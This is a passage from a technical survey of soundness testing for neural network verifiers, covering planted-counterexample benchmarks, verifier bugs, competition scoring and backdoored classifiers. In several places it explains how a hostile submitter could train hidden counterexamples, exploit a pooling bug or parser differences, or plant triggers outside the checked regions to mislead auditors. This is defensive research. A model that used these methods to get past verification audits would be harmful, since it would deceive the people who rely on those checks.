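$$\max\left(0,\ f_{\text{right}} - f_{\text{wrong}} + \lambda\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.01,$$

where $f_{\text{right}}$ and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ are the scores of the right and wrong labels. It falls to zero as soon as the wrong label leads by 0.01. The usual training loss would keep increasing that lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

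The second loss is ordinary adversarial training. In each round, PGD searches for the most damaging change to each of the 20 inputs, and the network is trained to label the changed inputs correctly. This conflicts with the first loss, and training on the newest changes often makes the network mislabel inputs with older ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained for 5,000 rounds, each time using all the changes from the last 300 rounds.

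For the final search, they used PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. All 260 planted points fooled their networks, and 206 passed the filter. In 22 of the 26 networks, at least seven of the ten points passed. Of the other four networks, one had no points that passed and two had one each.

The hidden counterexamples lie in very small regions. On one network with radius ε = 0.5, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly labelled point was about 0.00026, roughly one two-thousandth of the radius. On a Vision Transformer with ε = 0.2, the average distance was 0.00073.

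Both additions to the training were necessary. The table gives the average number of hidden counterexamples, out of ten, over five training runs of a small convolutional network.

| Coordinates and ε | Without the margin of 0.01 | Last 10 changes kept | Last 100 kept | Full method (300 kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, ε = 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 75, ε = 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 25, ε = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
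| 75, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

A hostile submitter could use the same method. The resulting network would have no oversized weights or hand-built switches, and an auditor who searched it with PGD and AutoAttack would find no counterexample, so the auditor would have to rely on the verifier's soundness.

### The bugs it found

Zhou and colleagues gave the 206 false claims to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds each. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits on neurons and one that splits the input region. Every "verified" verdict in the table below is wrong. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that some networks use instead of ReLU.

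| Network | False claims | α,β-CROWN, neurons / inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons / inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 coordinates, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 coordinates, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 coordinates | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision Transformer, 25 coordinates | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision Transformer, 75 coordinates | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

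Zhou and colleagues report these results as percentages, and one of the 100% entries is based on a single claim. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no errors, but neither can process Vision Transformers. No tool wrongly verified a claim about the networks that contain only fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs.

The errors on average pooling came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. An auditor who took the two tools' agreement as confirmation would have been misled. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

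The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's engine for quadratic programming.

### How the pooling bug loses a counterexample

Average pooling shrinks an image by replacing each window of neighbouring numbers with their average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. The library treated the two as equal, which means the windows sit side by side. When they weren't equal, it computed wrong bounds without warning.

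A row of six numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the kernel size is 3 and the stride is 2. The first window covers $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and the second covers $x_3, x_4, x_5$. Call their averages $P$ and $Q$, and let the score be

$$h = 0.5 - P - Q.$$

The claim is that $h$ stays positive when each number in the original input $(0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0)$ changes by up to 0.1. A verifier that assumes a stride of 3 places the second window over $x_4, x_5, x_6$ instead.

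| | Real network, stride 2 | Verifier's model, stride 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Second window | $x_3, x_4, x_5$ | $x_4, x_5, x_6$ |
| $h$ at the original input | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lowest $h$ in the region | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Raising every number by 0.1 gives a counterexample. In the real network, both windows contain $x_3 = 0.7$, so both averages are 0.3 and $h$ is −0.1. The verifier's model includes $x_3$ only in the first window, so it computes 0.1 for the second average and 0.1 for $h$. In this model, 0.1 is also the minimum of $h$ over the region, so the verifier reports "verified". Both strides produce two averages, so the later layers receive the right number of inputs and the program doesn't crash.

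PGD would find this counterexample immediately, because it runs on the real network and the score falls steadily in one direction. To fool a verifier that starts with PGD, a submitter would need both a bug in the verifier's bounds and a counterexample that PGD misses, which the training method above produces.

If the verifier's source code is public, the submitter can check which operators the verifier handles and what it assumes about them, then design the network around one that it gets wrong. In this case, the only suspicious feature would be a pooling stride that differs from the kernel size, which is a legitimate setting. The auditor could guard against this trick by rewriting the pooling layer as a convolution with equal weights, which computes the same averages, and checking whether the verdict changes.

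### Logic puzzles as networks

Testers can also know the correct answer in advance by building a network from a problem whose answer is known. The SAT ReLU benchmark does this by turning logical formulas into networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes it true.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes the construction. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause, a group of conditions at least one of which must hold, becomes a ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For "$x_1$ or $x_2$", the neuron computes $\max(1 - x_1 - x_2,\ 0)$. A negated variable enters as $1 - x$ instead of $x$. The first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, so it equals 1 only if every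 clause holds.

Take the three clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$", "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". The assignment $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ satisfies them all, so $y_1 = 1$ and the network has a counterexample. Adding "not $x_1$ or $x_2$" makes the formula unsatisfiable. But a network can also receive fractions, and at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$ all four neurons output 0, which again gives $y_1 = 1$. A second output excludes this case:

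$$y_2 = \sum_i \left( x_i - \max(2x_i - 1,\ 0) \right).$$

Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must have $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$. At the halfway point $y_2$ is 1, so it is not a counterexample.

An earlier proof that verification is as hard as satisfiability used a different condition to exclude fractions. The 2025 paper points out that every input between 0 and 1 meets this condition, so it excludes no fractions. With that condition, the four-clause network would have a counterexample at the halfway point, even though the formula is unsatisfiable. A benchmark built that way would have counted a correct "falsified" result as an error.

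To make a satisfiable formula, the benchmark's creators pick an assignment and add random clauses that agree with it. For an unsatisfiable one, they start with the contradiction "$x_1$ and not $x_1$". They then repeatedly replace a clause with two copies of it, adding a new variable to one and that variable's negation to the other, which keeps the formula unsatisfiable.

The VNN-COMP 2025 version had 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only nine of the others unsatisfiable. SobolBox found ten counterexamples and gave 33 wrong answers. Half of the claims here were false, which exposed guessing that had gone unnoticed on the taxiing benchmark, where almost every claim was true.

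### Known answers for program verifiers

SAT ReLU is also one of the nine categories of NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the set of 912 C programs on which CBMC, ESBMC and PeSCo were tested in the comparison of program verifiers above. The programs range from single functions to whole networks. Each comes with a claim to check, and 450 of the claims are true and 462 are false.

For functions of a single number, the researchers established the answer by trying every possible 32-bit input. This finds failures that can't occur in exact arithmetic. For example, the function $x/(1 + |x|)$ always increases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at an input about 0.000003 higher.

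Four of the eight tools gave wrong answers:

| Tool | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |

Ten of PeSCo's 34 "safe" verdicts were wrong, all of them on SAT ReLU networks, where PeSCo gave no correct answers. On average, the eight tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest.

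Some of the benchmark's answers are less certain than others. For the two categories taken from VNN-COMP, the researchers re-ran the known counterexamples to check that they still worked in C. For the 125 claims labelled "safe" in these categories, they had to rely on the verdicts of neural network verifiers, which reason about exact arithmetic, so any wrong verdict is also an error in the benchmark.

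An earlier edition of NeuroCodeBench exposed a serious bug in ESBMC, which the group behind the benchmark helps develop. Because one proof technique was implemented incorrectly, the 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers on the programs now in the benchmark. The 2024 version gave none, the 2025 version ten, and the 2026 version none. However, correct answers fell from 231 in 2025 to 114 in 2026.

### SoundnessBench in competition

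The α,β-CROWN team entered a version of SoundnessBench in VNN-COMP 2025, with 50 claims, all false. It uses only fully connected layers, convolutions, ReLUs and operations that rearrange numbers. It therefore couldn't have exposed the bugs in average pooling, Tanh or Vision Transformers that the original had found. The results table lists three tools:

| Tool | Falsified (correct) | Verified (wrong) | No answer |
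|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 32 |

The organisers scored the results in two ways, and the wrong answers earned points under the stricter one. That rule accepted a counterexample as proof against another tool only if it violated the property with no numerical tolerance when the organisers re-ran it. Allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ lowered CORA's score on this benchmark from 180 to −2,700 and NeuralSAT's from 420 to −1,500. Kaulen and colleagues attribute such disagreements to rounding differences between machines.

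The benchmark's description says that every claim in it is false, so the organisers could tell that these 30 verdicts were wrong without re-running anything. Kaulen and colleagues planned to explore using such known answers in later contests. The 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, still relied on re-running. Under those rules, a counterexample that missed the output condition by up to $10^{-4}$ earned full points for the tool that found it but didn't count against a tool that answered "verified".

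A benchmark in which every claim is false is easy to game. A tool could recognise the networks and never answer "verified" on them, which would give it a perfect soundness record. It would need counterexamples to earn points, but it could spend the whole time limit searching and never attempt a proof. Even without gaming, α,β-CROWN's perfect result does not show whether its proofs are sound, because it found a counterexample every time. If a submitter supplies the verifier as well as the network, an auditor should give little weight to a clean record on a public benchmark of this kind.

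For each network, the original SoundnessBench includes ten inputs with no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every claim is false. Zhou and colleagues also suggest hiding the planted counterexamples from developers. Both measures make it riskier for a tool to always answer "falsified", but one that always answers "unknown" still passes. The inputs without planted counterexamples don't prevent this, because nobody has proved that the claims about them are true. SAT ReLU does better because a tool has to prove the 50 true claims to get full marks.

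### What a clean pass leaves open

A verifier can also pass because it is too weak to finish a wrong proof. On the average-pooling networks, PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no errors, but they also didn't verify any of the inputs without planted counterexamples.

Zhou and colleagues measured how large a bug must be for SoundnessBench to detect it. They deliberately introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran both in input-splitting mode on four small convolutional networks.

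The first bug made the verifiers examine too small a region and tightened their bounds on the inner neurons by the same proportion. Every coordinate of a planted point has moved at least 98% of the way to the region's edge, so shrinking the region by 3% excludes the point. But no verifier wrongly returned "verified" until the region had shrunk by 26%, and on one network α,β-CROWN didn't do so until 50%. With less shrinking, the verifiers presumably couldn't finish a proof in time.

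The second bug made the verifiers discard a random share of the subproblems at each split. Wrong verdicts first appeared when they discarded 38% to 45%, depending on the network and the tool. Lower rates produced none, probably because each split creates two subproblems, and a verifier that discards 30% of them still has 1.4 left on average. Unless the verifier can prove enough of these, the list keeps growing and the verifier runs out of time before it can give a wrong answer. A longer time limit or an easier network might expose the bug at a lower rate.

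The planted counterexamples also differ from those in the roundoff attacks. The networks are trained to score the wrong label 0.01 higher than the correct one, a margin far larger than the changes rounding makes to an ordinary network's scores. A verifier can therefore pass every test in SoundnessBench and still miss the backdoor that Zombori and colleagues hid from MIPVerify.

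## Generated tests, bug reduction and competition cross-checks

The benchmarks above need networks whose correct answers are known in advance. Without a known answer, a tester can still compare a verifier's results with the outputs from running the network, the verifier's results on a rewritten copy of the network, or another verifier's results.

### Checking bounds against real runs

A tester can pick inputs from the region, run the network on them and check that each neuron's value lies in the range the verifier computed for it. A value clearly outside the range reveals a bug, whatever the verdict was. ACT, an open-source verification tool from the University of New South Wales, includes such a check. Ladner and colleagues attribute it to Liu and Sui's *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency* (2026).

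The earlier two-neuron network shows what the check adds. Its inputs range over $[-2, 2]$, its neurons compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$ before the ReLU, and the claim is that $y > -5$. Suppose a bug makes the verifier omit $x_2$ when it bounds these sums. It then computes a range of $[-2, 2]$ for both instead of $[-4, 4]$, derives $y \ge -4$ and reports "verified". The claim is true, so checking the verdict would not reveal the bug. But at $(1.5, 1)$ the first sum is 2.5, which is outside the computed range. A random point exposes the bug with probability one quarter, and ten random points all miss it only about 6% of the time.

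The check would also have caught some of the errors described earlier. In the pooling example with six numbers, the verifier's range for the second average was $[-0.1, 0.1]$, but the value at the original input is 0.2, so a single run would expose the error. In many runs on the six-neuron roundoff switch, MIPVerify's bounds fixed the neuron $C$ at 0, but the network gives $C = 1$ at any input below 0.5. The check has to run a separate implementation of the network, because the verifier's own model may contain the same mistake.

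Random inputs rarely expose slightly wrong bounds on large layers. A neuron that sums 25 inputs between −1 and 1 can reach 25, but for random inputs the sum's standard deviation is only about 2.9. A verifier that wrongly capped the sum at 12.5 would pass thousands of random tests. Following the neuron's gradient would reveal the error immediately.

Some bugs leave every bound correct. One of the artificial bugs that Zhou and colleagues introduced made the verifier discard subproblems. Suppose the claim about the two-neuron network is $y > -3$, which is false at $(2, 2)$. The verifier splits the square into quarters but loses the two where the inputs have the same sign. In each of the other two, the straight-line bounds on the ReLUs give $y \ge -2$, so the verifier reports "verified", and every range it computed is correct for its quarter. To catch this bug, the tester also has to check that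 each sampled point belongs to a piece the verifier examined. Deployment detectors also pass, because on the auditor's machine their neurons take exactly the values that the verifier predicts.

A developer can prove that the bounding rules are sound instead of testing them on samples. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing such rules and an automatic check of their soundness. For example, a ReLU whose input is at most $u$ has an output of at most $\max(u, 0)$. If someone types min instead of max, the rule gives an upper bound of 0 for $u = 4$, which is wrong because an input of 1 gives an output of 1. The researchers introduced errors of this type, swapped lower bounds for upper ones and confused neurons with those of the previous layer. The check detected unsoundness in every operation they tried, usually in under a second for the simple ones.

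*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes how such a proof can cover every network up to a chosen size. It replaces the concrete network with a symbolic one that represents them all, then passes the question to a logic solver. The size limits apply to the number of neurons in the previous layer and the number of symbolic variables. In the *ConstraintFlow* tests, both were 2,048 for weighted sums but only 10 for max pooling. The proof covers the rule as the developer wrote it in the special language. If the verifier runs a separate, faster implementation, that code can still contain a bug.

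### Rewriting the network

If two networks compute the same function, any property holds for both or for neither. A tester can therefore rewrite a network without changing its function and compare a verifier's verdicts on the two versions. If one is "verified" and the other "falsified", at least one verdict is wrong, and running the network on the reported counterexample usually shows which.

Take a neuron that computes $\max(z, 0)$, where $z$ lies between 1 and 3 throughout the region. This neuron is always on. An equivalent version uses two extra neurons:

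$$p = \max(z - 2,\ 0), \quad q = \max(2 - z,\ 0), \quad \max(p - q + 2,\ 0).$$

Since $p - q$ always equals $z - 2$, the result is unchanged for every $z$. But $p$ and $q$ can each be on or off within the region, so an exact verifier now has to handle two unstable ReLUs instead of none.

Relusplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen of George Mason University, generates equivalent networks by making stable neurons unstable. It is meant to turn old benchmarks that have become too easy into harder problems. The VNN-COMP 2026 version has 120 instances and includes the original networks and the rewritten ones, which get a time limit three times as long. A tester could compare a verifier's results on each pair, but "verified" for the original and "unknown" for the rewritten network would not prove a bug, because the rewritten one is meant to be harder.

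This test can reveal bugs that depend on how the network is written, such as the mistake in average pooling, if the rewriting replaces the affected layer. It can't reveal a bug that affects both versions alike, such as a misread property file. The two versions are equal only in exact arithmetic. At $z = 10^{-9}$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $2 - z$ to 2, so the rewritten neuron outputs 0 instead of $10^{-9}$. If the verdicts disagree only about a near tie, the cause may be rounding in the networks rather than a bug in the verifier.

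### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on large numbers of generated inputs to find failures. Applied to a neural network, it is another way to search for counterexamples. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes a fuzzer that alters inputs within the permitted region and keeps those that activate new neurons or violate the property. It can work on many properties at once, and it scales its step to the width of each input's range. If $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1,000, a setting of 0.1 gives steps of 0.1 and 100. With a fixed step of 0.01, crossing the range of $x_2$ would take 100,000 steps.

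On six image classifiers and more than 400 properties, the fuzzer processed up to 40 times as many inputs as a version that tests them one at a time, and found up to four times as many violations in the same time. Each violation would show that a "verified" verdict for that property was wrong.

A tester fuzzes a verifier by generating networks and property files. Developers of general logic solvers have done the equivalent for years, and Brummayer and Biere described it in *Fuzzing and Delta-Debugging SMT Solvers* in 2009.

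For very small networks, the tester can calculate the right answer. A ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight line segments, so its minimum over an interval is at an end or a bend. Random generation also covers unusual settings easily. auto_LiRPA computed wrong bounds for pooling layers whose kernel size and stride differed, and if a generator picks each at random from 1 to 3, they differ in six of the nine combinations. Random generation is much less likely to find the roundoff attack, because random weights almost never include two numbers around $10^{17}$ that cancel exactly, so the tester would have to add such values on purpose.

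### Property files that tools read differently

Property files should be treated the same way. Suppose a network returns its input, $y = x$, and $x$ lies between 0 and 1. There is a counterexample at $x = 1$ if the file defines one by $y \ge 1$, but none if it uses $y > 1$. A parser that treats the two symbols alike gets one of these cases wrong. Agate, a new verifier in VNN-COMP 2026, didn't support strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

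The competition has used the VNN-LIB format since its second edition. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. A submitter who supplies the property file could try to exploit these differences.

In a hypothetical attack that needs no change to the network, a file for the backdoored digit classifier limits the top-left pixel to at most 0.1 on one line and at most 0.04 thousands of lines later. In SMT-LIB, the language on which VNN-LIB 1.0 is based, both limits apply, so the pixel can't reach the trigger, which starts above 0.05. A faulty parser might keep only the first limit. A tool that applies both limits could then return "verified" while a tool with the faulty parser returns "falsified", each correctly for the region it read. An auditor who noticed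 only the first limit and ran only the tool that applies both would wrongly believe that the "verified" result covered the trigger.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict types and parsers for several programming languages. All the benchmarks in the competition's regular track included a version in the new format, and tools fell back to the 1.0 file when they encountered an unrecognized construct. During this transition, a submitter could supply two files that describe different regions. A formal grammar doesn't prevent a file from unambiguously specifying too small a region, so the auditor should write the property or at least print the region the tool loaded.

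### Shrinking a network that triggers a bug

A disagreement between two verifiers may involve a network with thousands of neurons, which makes the cause hard to find. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) shrinks the network while preserving the error. It takes the faulty verifier, a second verifier as a reference, and the network and property on which they disagree. Elsaleh and Katz decide which verifier is faulty by running the reported counterexample through the network. If the counterexample is valid, the verifier that answered "unsat" is wrong. Otherwise, the verifier that reported the counterexample is wrong.

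DelBugV then tries one simplification at a time. It keeps the smaller network if the verifiers still give opposite answers, or if the suspect verifier returns an invalid counterexample. If a verifier times out or crashes, DelBugV undoes the simplification and tries another. It stops when no simplification can be kept or time runs out.

DelBugV's main simplification removes ReLUs. It runs the network on the counterexample, replaces every active ReLU with its input and every inactive one with zero, and merges the resulting linear layers. Elsaleh and Katz illustrate this with an eight-neuron network with one input $x$, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output $y$. The property is whether some $x$ between 5 and 10 gives a $y$ in the same range, and $x = 5$ does, with $y = 5$.

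1. At $x = 5$, the second hidden layer computes 4, 2 and −2 before its ReLUs. Two are active and one is not. Merging this layer with the output leaves
$$y = 0.2a_1 + 0.75a_2 - 0.5a_3 + 6,$$
where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the outputs of the first hidden layer.
2. In the first layer, only the third ReLU is active, with $a_3 = 7 - x$. Merging this layer too leaves $y = 0.5x + 2.5$.

Both smaller networks still give $y = 5$ at $x = 5$, although they differ from the original elsewhere. If the faulty verifier also returns "unsat" for the last network, its developers can rule out how it handles ReLUs and check how it reads the property or handles a single multiplication.

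Another simplification merges two neurons in a layer. For example, two neurons that output 4 and 2 on the counterexample, with outgoing weights of 0.25 and 2, contribute $0.25 \times 4 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ to a neuron in the next layer. The merged neuron outputs their mean, 3, and gets an outgoing weight of 5/3, so the contribution is still 5. Convolutional layers must first be converted to fully connected layers with many zero weights.

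Elsaleh and Katz tried DelBugV on 13 disagreements from VNN-COMP 2021 that involved Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum. It removed 96.8% of the neurons on average, and never less than 95%. Eleven of the networks came from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and shrank from 310 neurons to between 6 and 13. The largest network shrank from 9,326 neurons to 12. In six of the 13 cases, only an input and an output layer remained, which means the verifiers still disagreed after DelBugV had removed every ReLU.

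These figures measure size, not how much sooner a developer finds the bug. The two verifiers can also swap roles during the process, so that the reference becomes the one in error. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely and suggest using several reference verifiers that must all agree. If two verifiers share a bug, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did through auto_LiRPA, they don't disagree, so DelBugV has nothing to shrink. A hostile submitter can also use DelBugV, since the smallest network that triggers a bug is a good starting point for building a larger network that triggers it.

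### Scoring tools against each other

The disagreements came from the competition, which checks verdicts by comparing different tools' answers. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones, and guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the chance of a penalty is below one in 16.

The competition organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to prove it with a counterexample. The organisers take the input from the counterexample and compute the output themselves, ignoring the output the tool lists. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that answered "unsat" (no violation) lose points. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, "unsat" earns 10 points without any proof.

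The penalty is also limited. In Ladner and colleagues' results, a tool whose points on a benchmark fall below zero receives a score of zero, so further wrong answers on that benchmark don't lower its score. Nnenum's single penalty on ACAS Xu reduced its score there from 98.4 to 90.3, while Agate's 46 penalties brought it to −6,050 points and a score of 0.

Rounding complicates the check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints, including the input limits, by up to a small tolerance. Take the network $y = x$ again, with $x$ between 0 and 1, and define a counterexample by $y \ge 1.00005$. None exists, so "unsat" is correct. With a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, however, $x = 1.00005$ counts as inside the region, so a tool that applies the tolerance can also correctly answer "sat".

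In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ran the network on it in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, a standard program for executing networks, using the processor of the machine type that the tool's developers had chosen. The input 1.00005 would now fail. But $x = 1$ is a legal input and misses the output condition by only 0.00005. Because outputs still have a tolerance, this counterexample and the contradictory answer "unsat" would both get full points.

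Fixing the runtime makes the decision repeatable, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't settle borderline cases for every implementation. It also means the competition wouldn't detect a backdoor that is active only in another runtime.

The table gives the 2026 results for the regular track. Its last column includes both wrong answers and missing counterexamples, so it isn't a count of false "verified" verdicts.

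| Tool | Falsified | Verified | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| CORA | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| ACT | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

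Bright, NNV and n2v also had no errors listed. Agate's developer attributes part of its result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. This fits a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft components, where the leading tools falsified 17 claims and Agate received 17 penalties. But the bug can't explain all of Agate's penalties. On a benchmark of image generators, Agate was penalized on 18 of 21 claims, and α,β-CROWN had verified eight of the 21. If those eight verdicts are right, at least five of Agate's penalties were for true claims, which have no counterexamples to write out.

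SobolBox's two errors may be more worrying than Agate's 955, because they cast doubt on its other answers. It received credit for 204 "unsat" answers, although its developer still describes them as unsound. Both of its penalties came from the image generators, where it was also credited with nine "verified" verdicts, one more than any other tool. With only two penalties for 204 credited answers, this kind of guessing improves a tool's score considerably.

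Vibecheck came second in both tracks, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0 in the regular track. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines bound propagation, MILP and branch and bound on graphics processors. It had no listed errors, unlike several tools that researchers had developed over years. But this means only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of its 1,947 "verified" verdicts. A wrong proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one if none of the 13 tools finds a counterexample.

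The checks are also less independent than the number of tools suggests. Both α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA. The organisers have published their evaluation platform, so an auditor can repeat the comparison on a private server, but should choose tools that don't share the code being checked. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with every "unsat" answer, so that tools would also have to justify reporting "verified".

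## Networks that are robust at every tested point and backdoored elsewhere

The tests so far check whether a verifier returns wrong verdicts. A submitter can also plant a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the regions the auditor checks, which leaves every verdict correct.

Each local robustness verdict covers one ε-ball, so verifying a classifier around 10,000 test images leaves every input outside those 10,000 balls unchecked. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, add that more balls won't solve this, because the input space has too many dimensions for a finite set of balls to cover in practice, and each ball takes noticeable time to verify.

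### A backdoor that needs no verifier error

As an illustration, take WK17a, the digit classifier from the roundoff attack. Let $p$ again be its top-left pixel, which is always 0 in MNIST. The submitter adds one neuron,

$$s = \max(p - 0.5,\ 0),$$

and adds $4000s$ to the score for the digit 0. Later ReLU layers pass $s$ along unchanged.

In a ball of radius 0.1 around any test image, $p$ lies between 0 and 0.1. The new neuron's input is then between −0.5 and −0.4, so the neuron is off throughout the ball. Interval arithmetic alone can prove this. With the neuron off, the network behaves exactly like the original classifier, so MIPVerify would again report an adversarial error of 4.38%, this time correctly. But if someone paints the corner pixel white, $s$ is 0.5 and the score for 0 rises by 2,000. WK17a's scores all lie between −1,000 and 1,000, so the network classifies every digit as a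 0.

Unlike the roundoff backdoor, this one doesn't depend on a solver error, so more careful arithmetic wouldn't expose it. PGD wouldn't either, because it searches only inside the ball.

Enlarging the balls to reach this trigger wouldn't help the auditor. It would take a radius above 0.5, and at 0.5 every ball already contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. The network gives that image only one label, so it can't be robust at that radius around two images with different labels.

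The balls cover a tiny share of the input space. A ball of radius 0.1 spans at most 0.2 of each pixel's range, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so one ball fills at most $0.2^{784}$ of the space, or about $10^{-548}$. Ten thousand balls fill at most about $10^{-544}$.

Volume is arguably the wrong measure, because nearly every point in this space looks like television static, which nobody would show to a digit reader. The auditor would rather cover the images that people recognise as digits, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally doesn't exist. Considering only recognisable digits also wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because a 7 with one white pixel in the corner is still plainly a 7 and lies outside every ball.

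### Switches that look like ordinary weights

A neuron connected to a single pixel would stand out in a network file. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) describes less conspicuous backdoors, written directly into the weights of trained networks without changing the architecture or retraining.

To find neurons the network can do without, the method switches neurons off one at a time and keeps those whose removal doesn't reduce accuracy on about 100 sample images. From these candidates, it selects the neurons whose activations differ most between images with and without the trigger, and increases their incoming weights until the two sets of activations overlap by less than 1%. It then raises the weights that lead from these neurons to the target label's score. In convolutional networks, it also replaces a few filters with copies of the trigger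 pattern, keeping the new weights below the layer's existing maximum.

Across four datasets, the triggers worked on at least 96% of images, and accuracy fell by no more than about 3 percentage points. On one MNIST network, a white 4 × 4 square worked every time, and accuracy fell from 97% to 95%. The edit took a few minutes on the standard networks and an hour on a face recogniser.

Hong and colleagues found that weight statistics were little help in identifying the altered networks. Adding random noise to the weights left the backdoors more than 98% effective, so the defence that disabled the roundoff switch wouldn't work here. After five rounds of further training on clean data, the triggers still worked on at least 88% of images.

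These tests measured accuracy and resistance to backdoor defences, not local robustness. Adding a white square moves an image far outside a ball of radius 0.1 around the original, but the larger weights might make the network less robust around ordinary images, which a verifier would detect. A submitter can run the same verifier first and adjust the weights until the verdicts look normal.

Hong and colleagues doubt that any defence can detect every such backdoor and compare the task to finding arbitrary malicious code in a compiled program. They would rather have the supplier prove that it trained the network exactly as the customer specified.

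### Verifying that no trigger exists

An auditor can also write a specification about triggers. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, assume that the trigger is a patch of known size that overwrites the same pixels in every image. The patch may have any content and any position. It counts as a backdoor if it sends at least a share $\theta$ of the test images to one target label. The check has four steps:

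1. Draw $K$ random test images.
2. For each position of the patch, let the pixels under it take any value from 0 to 1 and keep the rest of each image fixed. Bound propagation then gives conditions that any successful patch must meet on that image.
3. Combine the conditions for all $K$ images, since the same patch has to work on every one. If no patch can meet them at any position, the set is safe.
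4. Repeat with new sets until a statistical test reaches a decision.

A patch with success rate $\theta$ works on all $K$ images with probability at least $\theta^K$. For $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$ this is 0.59, so if a backdoor exists, at most 41% of the sets can be safe. If clearly more than 41% are safe, the auditor can rule out the backdoor with a small chance of error. For a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, this took 95 sets for target label 0 and 188 for target label 2.

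Pham and Sun checked 51 honestly trained MNIST networks for 3 × 3 backdoor patches. For 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target label, they proved that no such patch makes the network output the target label on all of the first 100 test images. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't rule out a patch that works on 99 of those images.

The full statistical check gives a more useful guarantee but takes longer, so it was run on only six networks, the largest with 250 hidden neurons. With $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, it cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. The average time for these four ranged from 31 minutes to almost eight hours. Lowering $\theta$ to 0.8 made the check slower, and some runs reached their ten-hour limit.

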